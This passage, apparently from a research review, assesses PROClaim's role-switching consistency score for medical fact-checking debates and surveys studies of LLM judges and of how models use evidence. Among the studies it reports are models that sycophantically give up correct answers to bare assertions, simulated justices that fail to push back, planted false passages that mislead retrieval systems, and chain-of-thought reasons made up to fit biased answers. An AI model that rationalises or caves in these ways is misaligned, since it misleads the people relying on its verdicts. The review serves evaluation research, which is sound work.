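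GPT-5 showed the strongest bias, on the coding problems. It was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. But on the simple instructions the bias was statistically clear for only two judges, and two Llama models were less lenient towards their own medical answers than towards other models'.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent bias in medicine, which is closer to PROClaim's subject. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher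 than the others did, by 1.22 positions on average. In conversations with simulated patients, the gap was about half as large.

Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced their bias toward their own answers, so the name attached to an answer is not the cause. A more likely explanation is that a model grades answers by the same standards it uses to write them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how familiar the text is to the judge.

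PROClaim's scores show no obvious favouritism, since DeepSeek-V3.2 got lower marks than GPT-5-mini both in the case study and on average. But DeepSeek-V3.2's average of 6.22 could still be generous, for example if other models would have given the same speeches an average of 5. The researchers would need at least one grader from outside the debate to find out.

### Do graders agree with people?

Some studies find fairly good agreement between models' marks and experts' marks. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of models that write appeal judgments, compared a model's marks with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. The correlation was 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.45 for factual consistency, where 1 is a perfect match. The factual consistency figure is probably more relevant to a test of how agents use evidence.

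In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of machine-written research reports. They agreed with a GPT-5.5 judge 68% of the time, but with each other only 58% of the time. However, there were only ten pairs, and the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, which used free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case and wrote a legal assessment. Three senior law students and three other models marked how thoroughly each assessment covered the steps the court follows. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the model graders and only 0.09 among the students. The models' marks correlated weakly with the students', at 0.16 to 0.33.

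Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The warning is fair, but the students are a poor standard too, because their marks varied so much from one student to the next that even an excellent grader would struggle to match them.

How well graders match people also depends on what they are grading. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people marked the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, which is relatively easy to verify, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective scales, it was 58% and 66% as high. Grading consistency is probably closer to the subjective scales if the grader isn't told what counts as "consistent".

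A more precise question might therefore help more than a better grader. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), models explained why a system had denied someone's request. An explanation counted as useful if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed. Three judges rated the stated reasons as correct in 84% to 89% of explanations. But given one useful explanation and one useless one, a judge would rate the useful one higher only about 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

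The researchers also asked directly whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed. With that question, the figure for one judge was 96% or 97%. The first question was the wrong one to ask, though the judges had not been wrong about the reasons, since a true reason can still make useless advice. Leaving out each judge's own explanations hardly changed the results, so self-preference mattered very little here.

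A consistency grader could answer similarly narrow questions, such as whether the agent called the same study strong in one debate and weak in the other, or whether it stopped mentioning a study it had relied on before. A person with both transcripts could check the answers in a few minutes.

### Does well-rated reasoning lead to correct answers?

There is some evidence that models whose reasoning scores higher also perform better. *TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of a model's arguments, and these scores rise with accuracy across 273 combinations of models and benchmarks. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates the reasoning behind a model's most confident answers, and finds that models with higher ratings on one benchmark tend to do better on others.

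But these are mostly comparisons between averages. Stronger models tend to write better arguments and give more correct answers, so ratings and accuracy will rise together even if the ratings do little to show which of a single model's answers are right. Someone who checks a health claim with PROClaim needs to know whether to trust that particular verdict.

For individual answers, the link looks much weaker. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, applied eight automatic measures of reasoning to 3,000 arguments from debates about whether a claim followed from the evidence. No measure had a correlation with correctness stronger than 0.21. The correlation for consistency was 0.076, so it accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in correctness. Ji's consistency measure uses software to look for contradictions and does not compare two debates. PROClaim's score does, so it could predict correctness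 better, but there is no published evidence that it does.

*TimeOmni-o1* (2026) reports a clearer difference. GPT-5.4 rated how well a model's reasoning supported its answers to questions about data that change over time. The ratings averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correct answers and 4.43 for wrong ones. They therefore carry some information about correctness, but a reader who saw only a 4.43 would hardly suspect a mistake.

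Better-rated reasoning also didn't improve predictions in the human-rights study. When Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an expert's step-by-step instructions, the students' average mark for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the model's accuracy in predicting the court's ruling fell from 82% to 77%. The drop was one case out of 22, so the instructions may not have done harm. The model would have done equally well by predicting a violation every time.

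*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably. Contradictions are a partial exception, because a reader can spot one without knowing which statement is true. But a grader has to know what the studies found to judge whether an agent used its evidence fairly, and PROClaim's grader works from the debate transcripts.

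### Agreement without accuracy

Chowdhury and colleagues provide an example of agreement and accuracy moving in opposite directions. They measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each reject 80 out of 100 claims. If they voted at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68 claims (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends corrections of this kind because a very common verdict can by itself make raw agreement look high.

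When Chowdhury and colleagues removed progressive retrieval, the search for new documents during the debate, the judges had about 38 documents per claim instead of 68. Agreement between the judges rose from an average kappa of 0.468 to 0.599, but accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, or nine of the 120 claims. The authors call this an "epistemic bubble".

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of progressive retrieval, because the version without it also had a limit of three rounds and lacked some of the rules for ending a debate early. But the most accurate of the full system's three runs, at 95.0%, had the lowest kappa, at 0.429, so those runs don't suggest that agreement is a sign of accuracy either.

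Judges can agree and be wrong because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The study's main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

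Judges' errors were still correlated when the judges were better models from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Chowdhury and colleagues describe their judges' errors as complementary but don't report this correlation. Adding graders may therefore make a consistency score less trustworthy than the number of graders suggests.

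Copies of the same model can share even more of their errors. Ji had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and an expert, who debated the same evidence for two rounds. Second-round arguments added little to what the agents had already said. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across six datasets, although the sceptic was noticeably more independent on two of them. In another experiment, Ji tried eight versions of the agents' instructions, and 49 of 120 claims came out wrong under every version.

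The agents' confidence was also consistent between rounds, but it was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first round and at only 0.10 with being correct. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

PROClaim uses different models and lets them search for new evidence, two of the remedies Ji suggests. But its consistency score compares each model with itself. If GPT-5-mini learned in training to misread a certain kind of study, it may well misread it in both roles, and the repeated error would give the grader no reason to lower the score.

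Something like this may have happened with the autopsies. Both debaters and the expert witness cited them as proof of myocarditis, but the papers they were very probably citing hardly support that claim. Because all three models agreed, the claim looked well established, and a grader who read only the speeches could not have known that it wasn't.

### The score as a warning signal

A flawed score can still help find debates that went wrong. You don't need the correct answer to compute it, and once the second debate exists, grading it takes only one more model call. Running the second debate takes more computation, and PROClaim used 43% more tokens per claim with the role switch than without it.

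A low score could mean that an agent lost track of a negatively phrased claim, cited a study that doesn't exist or never took its new side. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 debates have a fault of this kind, and the grader gives a low score to 80% of them and to 10% of the others. It would give low scores to 135 debates, only 40 of them faulty. A person could still find 40 of the 50 faulty debates by reading 135 debates instead of 1,000.

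Only ten of the other 865 debates would have such a fault. But any of the 865 verdicts could still be wrong for another reason, so a high score does not justify skipping other checks. PROClaim does almost the opposite, rewarding a high score more than it penalizes a low one and using no human review.

Chowdhury and colleagues go further and describe instability during a debate as a "logic lie detector". Their evidence is a plot of selected debates in which the agents' ratings of their own performance fluctuated more when the verdict was wrong. The plot does not show the consistency score, and they do not report how many wrong verdicts this signal would detect or how many correct ones it would flag.

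### What a trustworthy score would have to report

- Separate marks for even use of evidence, absence of contradiction and adoption of the role. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, do something similar, marking debaters from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justifying claims and citing specific evidence. A severe fault, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction, reduces the total to zero. The researchers plan to test whether these marks predict correct answers, but have not yet done so.

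- The name of the grader and its exact instructions, along with marks from at least one model that took no part in the debate.

- The spread of scores when the grader reads the same debates several times. A small spread is necessary but not enough. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose marks were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

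- Agreement with people who have read the documents, and how well those people agree with each other.

- A baseline from mismatched speeches. *TimeOmni-o1* estimates a chance level by pairing a model's reasoning with the answer to a different question. For PROClaim, the grader could read GPT-5-mini's speech as Plaintiff and DeepSeek-V3.2's speech as Defense, presented as the work of one agent. If this pair also scored 9 out of 10, the score would reveal very little about either model.

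- The share of planted faults that the grader catches. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested simulated Supreme Court justices with advocates who suddenly conceded their case and argued for the other side, and with speeches that contained ten kinds of flaw. They found that the simulated justices could seem realistic to human readers and still be sycophantic, failing to push back when they should. A tester could likewise add a contradiction or a non-existent study to a debate and see whether the score falls.

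- The accuracy of verdicts at each level of the score, separately for true and false claims. For PROClaim, this would take no further debates.

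## Does arguing both sides improve or change the final answer?

Making the agents switch sides could improve PROClaim's verdicts even if the consistency score is worthless, because the judges get a second debate to consider. It could also be a good test without changing any verdict.

Chowdhury and colleagues report more accurate verdicts with role-switching. On 120 claims about COVID-19, their full system was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a version without the role switch.

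### A gain of five claims

The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals five claims. The table shows this result alongside those of the other versions the researchers tried on the same claims. The last three columns are averages per claim.

| Version | Correct out of 120 | Debate rounds | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98 | 5.47 | 67.5 | 210,900 |
| No role switch | 93 | 2.88 | 54.0 | 147,300 |
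| No self-reflection | 97 | 7.06 | 81.5 | 247,300 |
| One judge instead of three | 94 | 5.29 | 68.8 | 195,900 |
| No progressive retrieval | 89 | 6.00 | 37.5 | 188,900 |
| GPT-5-mini, called once | 103 | none | 19.3 | not reported |

If we treat the versions with and without the switch as independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −6 to +14 points. Switching might therefore help a lot, do nothing or do some harm.

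That calculation is crude because it doesn't account for both versions judging the same claims. A better one would count how many verdicts the switch corrected and how many it made wrong, but the paper gives only the net difference. At best, the switch corrected five verdicts and made none wrong, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If it corrected 15 and made 10 wrong, the probability would be about 42%.

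The full system's accuracy also varied widely when the researchers reran it. Its three runs scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, and the headline figure of 81.7% comes from a majority vote across them. At least one run was right on 115 claims, but the majority was right on only 98. If every run covered all 120 claims, exactly one run was right on 17 of them, and it must have been the first run in at least 16 of those cases. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to randomness in how the agents interact, but randomness should have spread these successes more evenly across the runs, so something about the first run was probably different.

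It is also unclear whether the 77.5% comes from one run or from a vote across several. If it comes from one run, we should compare it with the full system's three individual runs. It is lower than all three, which is weak evidence that the switch helps, but it is only 1.5 points below the worst.

### A second debate without a switch

Even if the gain is real, the switch may not have caused it, because the version without a switch also had no second debate. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the extra documents to the switch, but the agents would also have searched for more documents in a second debate with their original roles.

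Switching could plausibly make this search better. A lawyer who has already asked for the studies that help one side may ask for much the same studies again, and the program would discard the duplicates. A different model in the same role might think of other questions. The researchers could test this by running the second debate with unchanged roles and the same limits on rounds and searches. Without this comparison, the result supports more debate and searching at least as well as it supports switching.

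Longer debates and more evidence do not always help, though. The version without self-reflection had the longest debates and the largest evidence pool, yet it got one fewer claim right than the full system. A difference of one claim means nothing by itself, but it is a reason not to assume that accuracy rises steadily with the number of documents.

In both debates, the case against the claim comes last. *Unlocking Multi-Agent Debate Potential* reports that placing the agent with the correct answer last ("Truth Last") can improve performance on reasoning tasks by up to 22%. If order has a comparable effect in PROClaim, the format helps the judges with false claims and hinders them with true ones. Letting the Defense open the second debate would balance this without extra computation.

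### One call to GPT-5-mini

The role switch uses an extra 63,600 tokens per claim, or about 1.5 million tokens for each additional correct verdict. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this is justified in medicine, where a wrong verdict can do far more damage than a large computing bill. They also describe the full system as the best trade-off, since none of the reduced versions matches its accuracy with fewer tokens.

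However, that comparison leaves out GPT-5-mini working alone, which beat the full courtroom by exactly as much as the full courtroom beat the version without a switch. Both differences could be due to chance, but it would be inconsistent to count the second as evidence for switching and ignore the first.

The better argument for the courtroom is that it leaves a record of which studies the program admitted, what each lawyer made of them and why each judge voted as it did. The autopsy papers showed that such a record is useful to someone who will check it, but these results give a reader who only wants the verdict no reason to prefer the courtroom. *Arguing for the Truth*, a study on the forum LessWrong that reversed its debaters' roles to reduce position bias, similarly found that debate usually helped a judge more than a single adviser did, but that whether debate beat answering directly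 depended on the task.

### Assigned stances as a remedy

Besides Jin and colleagues' fake-news detector and Zixuan Liu and colleagues' role-switching debate, several other systems assign stances only to get better answers. *Debate-to-Detect* keeps its agents on fixed sides to encourage different lines of reasoning and reduce confirmation bias. *Courtroom-LLM* (2025) assigns models the roles of prosecutor, defence attorney and judge, and reports classifying texts more accurately, especially ambiguous ones.

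*Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of why arguing both sides might improve the final answer. The researchers observed that a model asked to check its own answer often repeats it. When GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, reviewed its answers or debated with copies of itself, more than half of the remaining errors occurred because it kept a wrong first answer or because every copy started with the same wrong answer.

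Their method therefore assigns each possible answer to a separate agent, which has to explain why that answer is correct. A critic then tries to persuade each agent that it is wrong, the agent replies, and a judge reads all the exchanges and picks an answer. All the agents are copies of one model, so the same model argues for every side without seeing what it wrote for the others. This is very close to a role switch with a state reset, except that nobody grades the agents for consistency.

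In the main experiment, the method beat the best alternative on all five sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. On a test of common-sense knowledge, it scored 79.3%, compared with 77.3% for taking the most common of seven answers. That is a difference of six questions out of 300, and the method used more than three times as many tokens. The gains are small, but they also appeared with two small Llama models. Current models are far stronger than the models tested, so the size of the benefit today is unknown.

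In an additional experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the critic and gave the judge only the one-sided explanations. Accuracy on the common-sense questions fell to 75.0%, close to the 74.7% scored by simply asking the model to reason step by step. On a reading test, the one-sided explanations scored 76.3%, below the 78.3% for step-by-step reasoning. Writing a case for every answer therefore helped little or not at all by itself, which suggests that the benefit came from having the critic attack each case.

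More debate did not help here either. Accuracy fell as the number of rounds increased, so the researchers used only one round. They suspect that over several rounds the agents and critics drift from their assigned positions back to the model's own biases.

This drift gives some evidence about which answer is true, and a consistency score could easily discard it. On true-or-false questions, the researchers told both agents to hold their positions after hearing the critic, but in more than half of the cases one gave way and the two ended up agreeing. The agent defending the false answer seems to have given way in about 34% of cases and the agent defending the true one in about 24%. When an agent gave way, then, it was the one defending the false answer about 59% of the time. Giving way is therefore weak evidence that the answer an agent was defending is false, whereas PROClaim lowers its confidence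 when an agent's failure to adopt its role brings the consistency score below 5.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people also benefit from hearing two sides. Participants judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after either a debate or advice from a single AI consultant, and their accuracy was 4–10% higher with debate. The gain was largest for people with mainstream beliefs, at up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims, but people who were sceptical at first also moved towards accurate views.

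This result supports debate in PROClaim's subject area, but not necessarily switching sides. PROClaim's judges already have a case for each side after the first debate. Switching lets a second model argue each side, which is useful if the first argued it poorly. For example, if GPT-5-mini missed the best argument for a claim, DeepSeek-V3.2 might find it. The benefit should then be largest when the two models differ greatly in skill. The researchers could check this by seeing whether the five additional verdicts came from cases where the first debate was lopsided.

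### Does writing for a side change a model's own answer?

Switching sides might also affect the agents themselves. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the position they defended, particularly if they feel they chose to write it. Psychologists usually explain this as a drive to keep attitudes consistent with behaviour.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether GPT-4o does something similar. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision. They instructed it not to base its answers on the previous task and to give its "true perceptions", drawing on its broad knowledge.

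The essays had a large effect anyway. In the first study, with 50 runs of each kind, the average rating was 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay and 1.03 below after a hostile one. After the control essay, it was almost exactly at the mean.

The second study, with 900 runs, compared two ways of requesting the essay. In one, the prompt told GPT-4o that it could choose freely which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the other, it simply demanded a particular essay, which is much closer to what happens in a debate. The ratings, again in standard deviations from the mean, were:

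| Essay | Demanded | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile essays was 2.32 when the prompt offered a choice and 1.76 when it required the essay, so about three quarters of the effect remained without any appearance of choice.

Lehr and colleagues put most weight on the other quarter. They acknowledge that a model may speak well of Putin simply because it is continuing the page of praise it has just written, which they call a "context window effect". They argue that this effect should be the same whether or not the model seems to have a choice, so the difference between the two conditions suggests something like a human sense of self. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the result.

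This inference is premature because the prompts offering a choice contained different words from the prompts making a demand, and a model's predictions depend on all the words in its context. Models also learn from text about people, including people who defend what they chose to do more strongly than what they were told to do. GPT-4o could reproduce that pattern without having a self to protect. The study also had no condition in which the model read an essay credited to someone else, so it can't separate the effect of writing an essay from the effect of reading one.

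The researchers describe the effects as larger than those usually found in humans, but this comparison also needs care. They measured the effects against the variation among repeated runs of one model, which is likely to be smaller than the variation among different people. When a model gives nearly the same rating every time, a modest change on a seven-point scale can look very large.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for role-switching tests, because GPT-4o still gave a different answer to a neutral question after it had written for an assigned side and been told to disregard what it wrote. The finding concerns one old model and one politician, and GPT-4o had no studies to consult and no opponent to answer it. It is still a good reason to check for the same effect in debates.

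Conversations between models suggest that arguing both sides will not always move the final answer in the same direction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) assigned models to support or oppose a position and rated their stances from 1 to 5 throughout the conversation. When different models talked to each other, some moved towards neutrality. GPT models assigned to oppose the position sometimes became more supportive, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. An agent's own speeches may move it towards its assigned side while its opponent's speeches move it away, and which has more influence may depend on the model.

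### Why this complicates a test that keeps the first debate

Resetting the agent's state should keep such a shift out of the second debate. The shift becomes a problem if a tester leaves the first debate in the context to look for anchoring.

Suppose a model says, when asked neutrally, that a drug doesn't work. The tester makes it argue that the drug works, then makes it switch sides with the first debate still visible. We would expect it to argue well against the drug, since that matches its original answer. But if writing the first case has changed its answer, it may now argue badly against the drug. A tester who had recorded only the original answer might mistakenly blame the documents or the model's skill for the weak argument.

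A tester who noticed that the agent changed its answer after the debate still would not know whether the change was a fault. The agent has also read several rounds of evidence, and it should change its answer if the studies are good enough. But the change could also come from its own speeches or its opponent's.

Random assignment can separate some of these. The tester would ask the neutral question, randomly assign copies of the model to argue for or against the claim using the same documents, and then ask the question again. In an invented example, the model first gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. After the debate, copies that argued for it give it 70%, and copies that argued against it give it 40%. The debate as a whole raised the average estimate by five points, from 50% to 55%. The assigned role moved estimates another 15 points in either direction, which is half the gap between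 70% and 40%.

This only works if the documents stay fixed. If each lawyer searches for studies that help its own side, as in PROClaim, the two groups will have read different evidence, and some of the 15 points may be a reasonable response to that difference.

A third group could read the same speeches with another model named as their author. If this group's answers shifted as much, the one-sided text alone could explain the change. If they shifted less, the model would be giving extra weight to text it took to be its own, as Gemma 3 12B did with its visible answers about latitudes.

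The wording of the neutral follow-up question matters too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the prompts that led models to choose the judge's side also told them that their goal was to win. The question should therefore not mention a judge or a contest, since either might lead the model to choose the side that looks easier to win with.

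## Which tests show more directly whether a model follows the evidence?

A role-switching test changes an agent's side but keeps the documents the same. To find out whether the agent follows the evidence, a tester has to change the documents and keep the role and question the same. *EviScope* (2026), a small benchmark for systems that answer from documents, does this with 40 questions. A system that works from its documents should give the same answer when the tester adds irrelevant passages and stop giving it when the tester removes the supporting passage.

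Watching agents change their minds during a debate can't replace tests that vary the evidence. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each agent's stance moves between rounds and whether it moves towards the rest of the group, weighting each move by the quality of the agent's reasoning. These measures match people's preferences among debates better than consensus does. But the study never varies the evidence, so an agent that moves towards the group may have found the group's arguments convincing or may just have been outnumbered.

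### Removing or reversing a document

The simplest test is to delete the evidence a model says it used. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. A model that had relied on the deleted sentences should answer that there is not enough information.

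One of the datasets was Check-COVID, the source of PROClaim's heart-damage claim. GPT-4o-mini at first gave the right verdict on 88.6% of the Check-COVID claims. Once the sentences it had cited were removed, it still gave the right verdict on about 30%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.1% and about 46%.

Deng and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence, which seems too strong for Check-COVID. Medical abstracts often state a finding more than once, so a model can lose the sentence it cited and still have good grounds for its verdict. After four deletions, GPT-4o-mini gave the right verdict on only about 2% of Check-COVID claims, compared with about 19% on FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. Memory is a more likely explanation for the FEVER result.

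The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. After ordinary training on claims paired with their evidence, the model was right on 87.9% of Check-COVID claims and still right on about 80% after the first deletion. When the training also included examples with the decisive sentences missing, the model started at 88.9% and fell to about 7%. The two models started with almost equal accuracy, so those scores could not reveal that only the second needed the evidence. However, the second model had practised almost exactly this test, and saying "not enough information" when a sentence is missing is a much narrower skill than weighing one study against another.

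Deleting evidence shows whether a model needed it, and reversing it shows whether contrary evidence can change the model's answer. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a system had already answered correctly without documents and edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. In one case, the edit replaced the game Tomb Raider with Uncharted. One prompt told the system to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, and another let it overrule them using its own knowledge.

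On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer about 20% of the time with the documents-first prompt and 8% with the other prompt. Four agents trained to search for information averaged 48% and 38%, respectively. With the documents-first prompt, all 15 systems together adopted the planted answer 37% of the time when it came near the end of the passage and 30% when it came in the middle, although an answer's position has no bearing on whether it is true.

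By this measure, GPT-5.6 follows evidence much less than the search agents do. But it was right to resist, since someone who knows the answer to a trivia question shouldn't abandon it over one sentence. A tester therefore also needs questions that the model gets wrong on its own but the documents answer correctly. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, two small models adopted planted answers more often with the documents-first prompt, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, but didn't clearly correct more of their mistakes. *DERELAB* (2026) also supports testing both directions, since the models it tested handled new information better when it agreed with their current answer than when it went against it.

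### Opinions, empty text and real arguments

In a debate, much of the evidence reaches an agent through its opponent's arguments. If the agent changes its answer after reading one, a tester needs to know whether the argument's content caused the change, since the agent might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' responses. The copies changed 37% of their answers.

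In a second experiment, the prompt presented the correct answer as the model's own, then introduced one other agent that favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers varied what this agent contributed. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer across 500 cases.

| The other agent's contribution | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
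| An assertion that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that does nothing to solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o gave up the correct answer almost two thirds of the time after a bare assertion of a wrong one. Empty text that only looked like an argument raised that rate by 13 points, and an actual argument raised it by only 9 more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer less often after empty text than after an assertion, but an actual argument raised its rate by 25 points over the empty text. It apparently distinguished actual arguments from empty ones much more than GPT-4o did.

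The rates are inflated because the researchers picked cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The argument was also about 100 tokens longer than the empty text, which was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion. Every argument in this experiment was wrong. A model that follows the evidence should resist wrong arguments and accept sound ones, so a full test would also need correct arguments against wrong answers.

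Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, used real arguments about the wrong topic as a control. The study used 30 contentious historical, political and religious questions, each with several arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10% of the questions without any arguments and to 43% when given a paragraph of relevant ones. It answered yes to only 7% when the arguments came from another question in the same category, so the content clearly mattered for this model. But for Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, arguments from another question worked just as well as relevant ones in some versions of the test.

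In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models debate opinion questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. During the debate, a model rated how far it agreed with its own earlier statement, on a scale from 1 to 7. Before answering, it read either its opponent's latest reply or, as a control, a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length. In exchanges where both sides mildly disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after the neutral text and 5.81 after the opponent's reply. For Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, the ratings were 6.97 and 6.84.

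The arguments therefore had some effect on Qwen beyond that of extra text. But they hardly changed its answer to the original question. In the same kind of exchange, the probability it gave its chosen option fell from 91.2% to 90.9%. Qian also secretly instructed some debaters to oppose whatever they had just read. Their partners then disagreed in 76% of replies, up from 26%, but changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Frequent disagreement in a transcript may therefore be a poor guide to whether any debater changed its answer. But these questions have no correct answer, and the debates introduced no new documents, so keeping the same answer was not necessarily a fault.

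### When the better reasons are in the minority

A model could also respond to evidence crudely, by counting the sources on each side. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested for this by having models decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models could read the whole paper and the authors' reply to reviewers, both of which stayed the same while the reviews changed. Some reviews cited specific content from the paper, while others were generic enough to apply to almost any paper.

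One experiment used 119 papers on which the real reviewers had split three to one. The researchers gave the specific reviews to the majority in one version and to the minority in the other. The models made the same decision in 691 of 711 pairs. The majority usually agreed with the conference's actual decision, so the models may have reached their decisions by reading the paper. The result therefore doesn't establish that the quality of the reviews made no difference.

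To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the models three generic reviews that opposed the conference's decision and one specific review that supported it. The models sided with the generic majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Without any reviews, they disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews account for only about 17 of those 48 percentage points.

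Specific reasons did influence the models somewhat. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, the models sided with the specific reviews more often than they would have from the paper alone, whichever side those reviews took. But a large enough majority evidently outweighed better reasons. In a smaller experiment with four models, they followed the generic side 28% of the time when it had a two-to-one majority and 62% of the time when it had a four-to-one majority.

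Telling the models about their duties, including a warning not to just count votes, reduced the 48% to 28%. It also lowered how often they followed a majority of specific reviews, from 99% to 91%, so part of the improvement may come from the models following majorities less often in general.

A tester could adapt this design to medical evidence. Suppose three studies find that a drug works and one finds that it doesn't. In one version, the dissenting study has 2,000 patients and the others have 40 each. In the other, the dissenting study has 40 and the others have 2,000 each. An agent that weighs the studies should be much less confident in the drug in the first version, although the count is three to one in both.

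### Asking the question both ways

A tester can sometimes expose invented reasons by reversing the question, without changing any documents. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of questions in which the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, now arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

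Compared with the first answer, the second looks like it gives a reason made to fit its conclusion. Someone who read only the second might find it just pedantic. In other pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film depending on the question.

The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair only if the model was far more accurate on one version than on the other, and if this difference matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of pairs counted was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All these models are old, and the rates do not simply follow general ability, so current models would need to be tested separately.

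Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that different wording may lead a model to recall different facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's internal activity before it began to reason. Giving the model all the relevant facts with each question would help to show which explanation is right.

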